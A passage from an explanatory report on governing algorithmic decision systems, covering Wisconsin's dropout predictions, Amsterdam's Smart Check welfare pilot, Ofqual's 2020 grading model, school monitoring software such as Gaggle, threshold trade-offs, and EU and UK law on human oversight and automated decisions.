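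Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just either side of a cut-off. Nadia's trust could do the same around its threshold of 60. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to a pupil's predicted chance of graduating and labels her high risk if the total is below 0.785. There were 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of that cut-off, all in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. A high-risk label rather than a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For a moderate label rather than a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

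This does not prove that the system failed. An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile in Wisconsin and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The method gives no information about pupils far from the cut-off, or about how they would have done if the system had never existed. The study does establish that a state can predict dropout well for years and still not know whether the predictions help anyone.

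One reason is that the department recommended starting with high-risk pupils but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on acting on the scores. The paper also reports that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. So it is impossible to tell whether flagged pupils got no extra help or got help that didn't work. A governing body can avoid this by asking staff, before launch, what extra help they would give a flagged pupil and whether there is money for it. The same applies in a clinic, where a suicide-risk score will change very little if every patient leaving a ward already gets a call within two days and the team has nothing more to offer.

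Early-warning systems elsewhere may have done more. A US Department of Education trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils randomly assigned about half the schools to adopt such a system. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the trial as evidence that these systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Perdomo and colleagues view the results less favourably, reporting a small fall in chronic absence and no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. The trial measured results after one year, which is too soon to say much about graduation.

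The Wisconsin system could harm pupils through both its ranking and its label. Its scores were too pessimistic for everyone, but more so for White pupils. Among pupils with an 80 per cent chance of graduating, White pupils scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups needed help equally. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students object that the label "high risk" singles out students of colour and discourages the people it is meant to help. Both harms can occur together, because non-White pupils can receive the label more often overall and still wait longer than White pupils who are equally at risk. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says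 the stigma could be a civil rights violation if no demonstrable benefit offsets it. An analyst could have found the skewed ranking in the data, but the department would have had to learn about the stigma by asking pupils.

Districts could ignore the scores, and about a third did not regularly log in. Pupils had less say, and the two students write that many others were surprised to learn that the state was doing this at all. In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction itself withdrew the scores from schools, saying that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students.

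### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam involved the people affected much earlier. The Netherlands had already had several scandals over welfare algorithms, and the city set out to avoid another. Its model, Smart Check, would help decide which applications for social assistance needed closer investigation. According to an account published by the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, the city promised openness and a model that did not disadvantage vulnerable groups, and its aim was not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

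Amsterdam put real safeguards in place. Its model, which used 15 data points and had learned from past cases, marked each application as "research-worthy" or not, and an employee of the city's enforcement department then checked the result. The city described the system in the public Dutch Algorithm Register and spent years trying to remove bias from the model. It limited the pilot to April to July 2023, after which it would decide whether the new method was better for residents. Other authorities had done far less. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

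The city also consulted its Participation Council, a citizens' body that speaks for welfare clients on work and benefits. The council objected to the project, although Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) describes its contribution more mildly, as "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for almost two years, also objected. He told Braun, Geiger and Guo, for *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (2025), that he nearly fell off his chair when he heard in February 2023, two months before the pilot began, that the city planned to assess every application with an algorithm.

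Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, saw the same system as a way to make the welfare office more efficient and less biased, and he believed promising early results had proved the team right. But in the live pilot, Braun and colleagues report, the model still showed bias and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation. The alderman responsible decided to stop. Two parties on the city council, GroenLinks and D66, asked for an extra technical session on the model and its evaluation, held in March 2024. On 17 April, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council members agreed with the alderman's decision.

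Amsterdam had the power to stop Smart Check and used it before the system became routine, which most deployers have not done. But the city stopped because of the pilot's results, after the welfare clients' objection had not been enough. Their objection might have been just as strong if the model had performed well, since people can reasonably object to an algorithm screening them for wrongdoing however accurate it is. Even then, nothing in the arrangement would have required the city to act on their objection.

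### What a say can change

Forms of participation differ in how much power they give the people affected. In a consultation, those people comment and the governing body decides. Their comments can reveal harms that no dataset would show, such as the stigma of a label, and can change details of the system. But consultation cannot stop a determined government, even when the critics are prominent. The Dutch state introduced SyRI, a secret system that combined personal data to detect possible welfare fraud, despite major objections from the national data protection authority and the Council of State. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) recounts that only a court case ended it. Consultation has more influence when the authority must respond to the comments. Under the American notice-and-comment procedure, which Green would extend to algorithms,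 an agency has to justify its final rule in light of the public's comments, and courts often check whether it did.

In co-design, affected people work with the developers on the data, the wording or the screens. Parents at Nadia's school might have pointed out that children who change schools arrive with half their records missing. Co-design can therefore improve how a system works, but it usually starts after someone has decided what the system is for. This limit is serious in welfare, where local governments use predictive analytics mostly to identify the risk of fraud, according to *Data governance and citizen participation in the digital welfare state* (van Zoonen, 2020). Claimants who help to design a fraud model can make it less crude, but they cannot turn it into one that finds people who are missing out on benefits. The city may also cite their involvement as a reason to trust a system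 they would have refused. Ji makes a related point about power: once a system has defined need or risk as a score, it has already shaped which options people see as realistic.

A representative with a voting seat on the governing body has a say in the system's aim and rules as well as its details. She sees the papers before the contract is signed and can ask for the error rates. But one parent among twelve governors will change the outcome only if the others are divided or she persuades them. If she is outvoted, the board can still say that parents took part in the decision.

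Only a veto allows affected people to refuse a system that everyone else wants. It does not give them a better one, and it can be unfair to others in the same position. Parents who dislike the reading model might deny it to children it would have helped. It also matters who holds the veto. Cambridge's council can reject a surveillance tool, but it answers to all the city's voters, most of whom the tool may never affect. Benefit claimants and psychiatric patients are small minorities in any electorate, so a system could win the democratic approval that Green proposes even if nearly all of them objected.

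The case for a veto is therefore strongest where a system puts people under suspicion or can take something from them, and weaker where it offers help that they can decline. A compromise would let a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council suspend a project until the elected council had answered the body's objections in public and voted again. The city would then have had to defend the aim of Smart Check before it had any pilot results to discuss, though this would not have guaranteed the welfare clients a different result.

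All of these arrangements depend on people understanding what they are deciding about. Amsterdam's developers found explaining Smart Check clearly an important challenge, even with a standing council that specialised in benefits. A parent who spends one evening a month on a school board will need more help than that council did, and will need it before the trust chooses a provider.

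## Setting the target, the threshold and the rules

A governing body that approves a system also has to decide what the system predicts, how high a score must be before anyone acts on it, and what staff may then do. Software often comes with default settings for these. The body needs analysts to estimate the effects of each setting, but it should make the choice itself, because the settings determine who gets help, who comes under suspicion and who is harmed by mistakes, and data can't show which of those outcomes a school or benefits office should prefer.

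### When the target stands in badly for the aim

Organisations seldom have records of what they want to predict, so they use something close to it. A child protection agency may train its model to predict whether officials will take a child into care, which depends on the officials as well as the child. A school that wants to know which pupils are in danger can buy software that looks for worrying words and images on school accounts. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation, a former pupil in Lawrence, Kansas, told Lurye (2025) that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay. The essay did contain the words "mental health", so software that was better at finding them would have made the same mistake.

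A governing body can test a proposed target by imagining a pupil who would score high without being in danger, such as a girl writing an essay on Hamlet's thoughts of suicide. It can then imagine one who is in danger but would score low, such as a desperate boy who never writes about his feelings on a school laptop. The body should ask how common such pupils are, because they will cause false alarms and missed cases even if the system detects its target perfectly.

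A target may also suit a population and fail individuals in it, as many school-leavers in England found in 2020.

### How Ofqual graded a year without exams

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the government cancelled that summer's school exams. Ofqual had advised holding them with social distancing or, failing that, delaying them. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that calculated grades were its third option (Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). The education secretary then told Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years" (Williamson, *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, 2020).

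That aim concerns the nation's grades as a whole. The first aim on Ofqual's own list was to give individual students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. In its report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, Ofqual accepted that any method would give some students too low a grade and others too high a one. It thought that low grades would do far more harm, because students needed their results to move on to college or work, and this was a reason to be generous. The reasons against generosity were the minister's direction, the credibility of the grades, and fairness to students from the years before and after, who would compete for the same places. Ofqual decided to hold results broadly steady and to be lenient in the details where it could.

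Teachers sent in a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades, because research suggests that people judge relative ability better than absolute ability. For each school and subject, the model started from the school's past results and adjusted them if that year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting predicted grades to pupils in the order of the teachers' ranking.

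Suppose a school enters 25 pupils a year for A-level chemistry, and none got an A* in the years the model uses. If this year's pupils have similar earlier results, the model predicts no A* grades. Amir's teachers rank him first and give him an A*, but he can get an A at most, however good he is at chemistry. Ofqual knew about pupils like Amir. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor estimated that the problem affected about 0.2 per cent of grades. He said it was impossible to tell in advance which grades to change, so Ofqual relied on appeals.

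The treatment of small classes shows how a technical threshold can favour some people over others. No model can reliably predict the grades of a handful of pupils, so Ofqual used only teachers' grades for groups of up to about five, and gave them extra weight for groups of up to about 15. Ofqual had also simulated other cut-offs. The ones it chose would put the share of A-level grades at A or above about 0.9 percentage points over the prediction, compared with 0.4 for cut-offs of 1 and 10, and 1.5 for cut-offs of 10 and 20.

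These averages hid large differences between subjects. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools had groups that counted as small cohorts, compared with 9 per cent in mathematics. In the published results, the share of grades at A or above exceeded the prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin and 0.4 in mathematics. Pupils in small classes gained because teachers' grades tended to be generous, and Taylor acknowledged that this helped private schools in particular. Ofqual knew about the problem but could not find a solution.

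A-level students received their results on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1 per cent were lower than the teachers' grades, 58.7 per cent were the same and about 2 per cent were higher, according to Ofqual's report. The first figure is not an error rate, because almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Teachers' grades would have put 37.7 per cent of results at A or A*, compared with 27.6 per cent under the model and 25.2 per cent the year before. Many pupils would have missed their teachers' predictions in an exam, but nobody could know which ones.

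Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them will miss it. The model had to select those 200 without an exam, and every one of the 1,000 could reasonably think of herself as an A-grade student. Even when the total number of A grades is right, each of the 200 students who miss out can have a good reason to object.

Critics and officials also disagreed about whether the model disadvantaged poorer pupils. The committee's chair cited government figures showing that, compared with teachers' grades, the model cut the share of poorer pupils getting a C or above by 10.4 percentage points and the share of better-off pupils by 8.3. Ofqual replied that the gaps between groups were no wider than in earlier years. Both statements can be true, because the first compares the results with teachers' grades and the second with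 past exams. Ofqual's comparison fairly tests whether the model added to inequality, but it takes the existing inequality as the standard.

Ofqual consulted an external advisory group of ten people, chosen for their expertise in statistics and assessment. But the EDPS points out that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, and cites the case as an example of symbolic oversight. The Royal Statistical Society also offered help, but Ofqual wanted non-disclosure agreements. In July, MPs called for Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that the public could examine it. Ofqual released the details only on results day, according to Robert Halfon, who chaired the Education Committee.

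With more power, the advisers might have improved the treatment of small classes, but they could not have changed the aim, which the minister set. Taylor told the committee that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe the public would ever accept such grades, and that a better algorithm would have made little difference. He had an interest in saying so, since it moves the blame from Ofqual's design to the policy. But Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used their own versions of the approach, and they all had to abandon the calculated grades too.

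On Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams. It had agreed them with the minister's office, but the minister telephoned that evening to object, and Ofqual took them down that night. By Sunday evening it had concluded that only the teachers' grades were workable. On Monday it announced that every student would receive the teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020). The government had accepted the lower calculated grades to keep the distribution steady, but the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose to 38.1 per cent, according to Ofqual's *Grading GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2021*.

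### What a threshold trades

Ofqual had to weigh grades that were too low against grades that were too high. Anyone who sets a threshold makes the same kind of choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of schools screens 10,000 pupils for suicide risk and that 100 of them are at risk. Threshold A catches 80 per cent of the pupils at risk and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those not at risk. Threshold B, which is stricter, catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent.

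| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils at risk whom the system flags | 80 | 60 |
| Pupils at risk whom it misses | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| All alerts | 575 | 159 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13.9% | 37.7% |

Even at threshold A, about six alerts in seven are wrong. This threshold wrongly flags only one in twenty of the pupils who are not at risk, but there are 99 such pupils for every pupil at risk.

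Threshold A finds 20 more pupils at risk than B and causes 396 more false alarms, or 19.8 for each extra pupil found. A is therefore preferable only if missing one pupil at risk is worse than 19.8 false alarms. A missed pupil could die, but the harm of a false alarm depends on what happens after an alert. Twenty unnecessary friendly chats with a counsellor do little harm, while having police take twenty pupils to hospital against their will by mistake does a great deal. The benefit of finding a pupil is also uncertain, since most pupils at risk will not attempt suicide and help does not always prevent an attempt.

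The model can estimate how many errors of each kind a threshold will produce, but not how bad each kind is. An analyst who asks for the most accurate threshold has still chosen a one-to-one ratio, because overall accuracy counts a missed pupil and a false alarm as equally bad. B is better on that measure, because it classifies 98.6 per cent of pupils correctly, compared with 94.9 per cent for A.

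A more ambitious idea is to let a model learn the ratio from people's choices. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model meant to learn how people from many cultures would share out scarce humanitarian aid. So far it has learned only from a synthetic population, whose preferences Nowak fixed in advance so that he could check whether the model recovered them. With real people, he writes, there is "no answer key". A school might use such a model to estimate how many false alarms most parents would accept. The school would still have to decide whether the majority's answer is fair to the pupils wrongly flagged, who may come mostly from a minority.

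Governors can first agree what will happen after an alert, then ask parents, pupils and staff how many unnecessary interventions of that kind they would accept to find one more pupil. It is better to do this before anyone sees the provider's default threshold, which could easily become the starting point for the discussion. The number of alerts that staff can handle also limits the choice, but it is no reason to think the resulting ratio is right.

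### False alarms in American schools

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices. The companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, so outsiders depend on districts that keep their own records. In Lawrence, Lurye reports, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged nearly 800 of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

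About one alert in three was therefore worth attention, close to the share for threshold B in the invented example. This doesn't show that Lawrence had chosen well, because its figures count incidents rather than pupils, cover violence and other dangers as well as suicide, and rest on the officials' own judgment. They also leave out missed cases, as the DWP's figures on benefit reviews do, so the district cannot work out how many false alarms it is accepting for each extra pupil found.

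The principal's office at a Lawrence high school summoned students from a photography class because the software had wrongly flagged their photos as nudity. It had already deleted the photos from their accounts, and only students who had copies elsewhere could show that the pictures were harmless. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. A group of student journalists and artists sued the district in 2025, alleging unconstitutional surveillance. The AI Incident Database's *Gaggle AI Monitoring at Lawrence, Kansas High School Reportedly Misflags Student Content* also includes an allegation that the system blocked an email requesting records.

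Elsewhere the consequences were more serious. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may well have been in danger, and the figures do not show how many alerts were false alarms. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl in 2023 after she made an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates about killing Mexicans. Her mother said officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

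Most of the harm in the Tennessee case came from what adults did after the alert, and changing the threshold would not have made their response proportionate. The case is hard to describe as a simple detection error, because the girl did write the words and a person reading the alert might reasonably have wanted to talk to her.

Supporters of the software weigh its errors differently. Lawrence officials say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member there defended it as a trade "for the greater good". In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle alerts flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in one year, about 10 per cent of the district, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. A counsellor there said that even a false alarm let her get to know a pupil she might not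 have met. A low threshold would be much easier to defend if every alert led to a conversation with a counsellor.

The benefits are no better documented than the errors. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes such monitoring, objects that the company designed the measure itself. Without an independent estimate, a school board that describes the software as a trade-off doesn't know how many pupils it saves or how many it harms needlessly.

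### Rules that work in one direction

If one kind of error is much worse than the other, an organisation can require a person to make any decision that could lead to the worse one. For humanitarian aid, Nowak proposes that the system "may build a queue for human review" but may never reject anyone on its own. Wrongly putting a household in the queue wastes some of an official's time, whereas wrongly rejecting one might leave a family hungry. Nobody has yet tested the rule on real aid decisions with Nowak's model, and an official may be quicker to turn away a family at the bottom of the queue.

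The rule offers little protection when the money runs out before the end of the queue. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to rank households and aimed to reach the poorest 29 per cent in rural areas, but missed 53 per cent of them. A family ranked too low gets nothing, even if no one calls that a rejection. A one-sided rule therefore needs a second rule for the people at the bottom. For example, officials might read a random sample of low-ranked cases, or let anyone who has waited a month ask for a decision.

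Which direction is safer depends on whether being picked by the system helps or burdens the person. A place in the aid queue is an opportunity, but a Universal Credit review is a burden, so a protective rule for those reviews would be the reverse of the one for aid. The model could take a claim off the review list, but only an official could add one. In the school screening example, the software could bring a pupil to a counsellor's attention but could not close a concern that a teacher or friend had raised. Nadia's school could let a score of 60 secure a place in the reading group and require a teacher to hear a child read before refusing her a place.

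One-sided rules also shift burdens onto other people. Ofqual's final decision was one-sided because it let the calculated grade raise a student's result but not lower it. This helped students like Amir, but next year's applicants would have to compete with a year group that had unusually high grades. One MP told the Education Committee that he now had many more complaints about the reversal than about the original results. At Nadia's school, when a teacher adds a child to a full reading group, that child needs either money for an extra place or a place that would have gone to someone else.

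### What the written rules should contain

A governing body should write down its choices before the system goes live, in language that staff and affected people can understand. The table gives an example of a short set of rules for the invented screening scheme.

| Part | Question it should answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What good should the system do, and what comes first if aims conflict? | Offer early help to pupils at risk of suicide. A pupil's welfare comes before the school's reputation. |
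| Excluded uses | What may nobody use the scores for? | Discipline, admissions, or predictions about a pupil's family. |
| Threshold, with reasons | Which errors will it cause, and why are they acceptable? | Threshold A. The governors accept 20 unnecessary private talks to find one more pupil. |
| Permitted actions | What may the software do, and what may staff do? | The software alerts the counsellor and does nothing else. She talks to the pupil before anyone contacts an outside body, unless life is in immediate danger. |
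| Who may change it | Who can alter the settings or the rules? | The governors, by a recorded vote. The provider and IT staff may only propose changes. |
| Review date | When will the body look at the results, and what would make it look sooner? | After one term, or at once if an alert leads to an arrest or an involuntary hospital stay. |

Agreement on an aim is less useful than it seems. When Ofqual consulted the public on its five aims, 89 per cent of respondents agreed with them. But the aims could conflict, and Ofqual said only that it would look for the best balance. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of the 2020 grades across the UK, found that regulators who tested public acceptability had focused more on how grades would be calculated than on how the process would affect individuals. Fewer respondents might have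 agreed with Ofqual's aims if they had heard about Amir. A governing body can avoid this problem by applying its rules to a few invented people before it votes.

The body must also check that it can keep its promises about excluded uses and permitted actions. A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a school there can't promise that a counsellor will always talk to the pupil first. It can still decide not to scan pupils' chats, or it can tell pupils plainly what may happen after an alert.

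Changes need a named owner because even a sensible adjustment alters who bears the errors. When Lawrence changed its settings to reduce false alerts, the software may also have missed more pupils in danger, and an administrator dealing with complaints about deleted photos would have had little reason to consider them. The Office for Statistics Regulation recommends clear roles for the person who commissions a model, who in government is typically a minister, and for the team that develops it. Ofqual published and withdrew appeal rules over a single weekend, which shows how confusing it is for those affected when a minister and a regulator both appear to be in charge.

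At each review, the governors can compare the results with the numbers they approved. If they expected 575 alerts and got 1,500, they should find out why before they decide whether to continue. They also need to consider the rules together, not one at a time. Threshold A is acceptable in the example because a false alarm leads only to a private talk. If the governors later allow staff to send every flagged pupil for a compulsory psychiatric assessment, that reason no longer holds and they must choose the threshold again.

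## What the law requires of human involvement

Some of the rules a governing body writes for itself will repeat its existing legal duties. To find out which, it can ask, in order, whether the law bans the use, whether the system is high-risk, whether the decision is solely automated, and who owes which duty. In the European Union, the AI Act covers the first two questions. It regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate machines or toys. Data protection law covers the third, restricting certain decisions about people regardless of the software used. A school or clinic can have duties under both laws.

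The AI Act does not cover a British school that uses a British provider's software on British pupils, so suppose for now that Nadia's school is in Dublin.

### Is the use banned?

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Human oversight does not make these systems lawful, so a school could not install a camera that scores how bored or anxious each child looks, even if a teacher checked every score.

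The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret narrowly. A certified medical device used in a pupil's therapy could qualify, but a system meant to detect depression across a school would not. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or a person's way of typing. Software that searches the words pupils write for signs of distress, as Gaggle does with messages in American schools, therefore falls outside the ban, though pupils could well find it more intrusive than analysis of their faces. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may interpret the ban differently.

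### Is the system high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, or because it is a product (or a safety component of one) that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs assessment by an outside body. The table applies these tests to some examples.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that decides admissions or marks exams | Yes | Annex III lists both uses |
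| Nadia's reading model | Probably | Annex III covers systems that assess what level of education a pupil should get |
| A model that helps a public authority grant, reduce or reclaim a benefit | Yes | Annex III lists the use |
| A suicide-risk score sold to guide treatment | Probably | It is likely to be a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| A mood diary for general wellbeing | Usually not | It is not a medical device and has no listed use |
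| Software that scans pupils' messages for distress | Unclear | Annex III covers monitoring for cheating in tests, but not monitoring in general |

Annex III of the AI Act has no general category for mental health tools, although summaries of the Act often describe them all as high-risk. Those that are high-risk usually qualify through medical device law, where classification depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer declares. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A mental health tool can also be high-risk if it sorts emergency patients by urgency, if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for care, or if it recognises emotions from biometric data. An app that only offers breathing exercises meets none of these conditions. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changing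 how the Act applies to medical devices, so providers should recheck the medical device route before relying on it.

A provider can also argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that providers make this judgment themselves, without review by an authority before the system goes on sale. A system meant only to support a decision may still determine it if the reviewer relies on it too much. If the provider has claimed the exception, the Act's rules on automation bias would not apply, even though that bias is what makes the system risky. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to consider those rules before claiming the exception.

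The exception does not apply to a listed system that profiles people, which narrows the gap. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, behaviour or economic situation. Nadia's model predicts how a particular child will do, so its provider could hardly avoid the high-risk rules by calling the score preparatory. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check also profiles people, so its provider would have to argue that choosing which applications to investigate is different from evaluating who is eligible, and is therefore not a listed use.

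The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their developers change the design significantly, though those meant for public authorities have a separate final deadline. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on classification with practical examples.

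### What providers and deployers owe

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the law consolidated to 27 July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue about how much it must do to meet them.

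Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output. It sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law may waive this for the police and border authorities. A suicide-risk score, for example, doesn't need a second reviewer. In principle, a high-risk system could act by itself while someone watches and can reverse what it does. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), advises against this for most high-risk uses because the harm may be difficult to undo. In the guide's invented example of a system that proposes how much aid a family should get, a public official has to validate each amount.

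Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to create a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If a system with a use listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them. These duties fall on Nadia's school or its trust, not on the support coordinator personally. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Each country decides whether and how much public authorities can be fined, so a benefits office may face a smaller fine than the firm that sold it the model, or none.

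### Awareness of a bias, but not its causes

Suppose the coordinator has 300 scores to check in one afternoon. She reads a warning at the top of her screen that people tend to rely too much on computers, but by the fortieth score she is approving everything.

Laux and Ruschemeier worry about roughly this situation. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, how the screen presents information, and whether reviewers have to answer for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and most of the other factors. But Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Article 14 gives the duty concerning it to the provider alone, and a provider could easily conclude that a warning is enough to meet that duty.

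Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this conclusion would be legally wrong. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they think a warning that changes nothing does not satisfy it. They also think Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, which would make deployers responsible for the causes they control. Both arguments are plausible, but a court might not accept them, because "to remain aware" is weak wording on which to base a duty to cut someone's caseload.

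The Act could also help by letting a provider specify oversight measures for the deployer and requiring the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If the provider of Nadia's model specified that nobody should review more than forty scores a day, a school that ignored the limit would have to justify doing so. But Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff, and few providers will want to tell customers that the product requires more people.

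As a remedy, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on what causes over-reliance and what reduces it. Testing each oversight scheme for automation bias would be the most thorough approach. Laux and Ruschemeier expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost, and offer a checklist verified by psychologists as an alternative. The checklist is much more realistic for a small school, which can't be expected to follow a research literature.

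The reference to research could also go into Article 14 itself. Laux and Ruschemeier chose standards because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon, whereas standards bodies were still drafting. Automation bias is only one way reviewers go wrong. Some people distrust an algorithm even after seeing it do better than a human, and a provider anxious to comply might design a system that encourages reviewers to reject good outputs. At Nadia's school, that could mean taking reading places from children who need them. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the standards to cover all relevant biases.

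The standard on human oversight, logging and transparency, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standard's wording may therefore affect reviewers' working conditions more than Article 14 itself does.

### When the score is the decision

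A high-risk system may be lawful under the AI Act and still produce a decision that data protection law forbids. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

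An organisation can seemingly avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for someone whom a bank then refused a loan. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

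The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise people would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with the AI Act does not ensure compliance with the GDPR. A score may still have been decisive even if the reviewer was trained, warned about automation bias and given the power to override it. The two laws also differ in scope. Article 22 of the GDPR applied to SCHUFA's scoring, which Laux and Ruschemeier say is unlikely to count as an AI system under the AI Act.

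It is less clear how far the ruling extends. In that case, one company produced the score and another issued the refusal. No third party is involved when a city runs its own model and its own officials decide, but the court's concern that the protection would otherwise be empty seems to apply equally. The decision must also have a significant effect on the person. Losing a benefit clearly qualifies, but being placed in a reading group might not, even though a recital to the GDPR states that solely automated decisions should not concern a child.

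Frequent agreement with a model doesn't prove heavy reliance, just as it didn't prove automation bias among the Durham police. But heavy reliance, unlike automation bias, can exist even when the model is right. A court would want to know what the officials considered besides the score, and whether that could have changed the result.

### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

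The new law is more permissive than the EU's. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, an opinion piece written while Parliament was considering the bill, describes the change as a material relaxation. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions, as long as people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. However, clinics gain much less freedom than lenders, because the Act keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. These decisions generally require explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest.

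The definition matters because these safeguards apply only when human involvement is not meaningful. If an official approves a computer's refusal without reading the file, and her department successfully claims she was meaningfully involved, the claimant has fewer rights under these rules than if the refusal had been fully automated.

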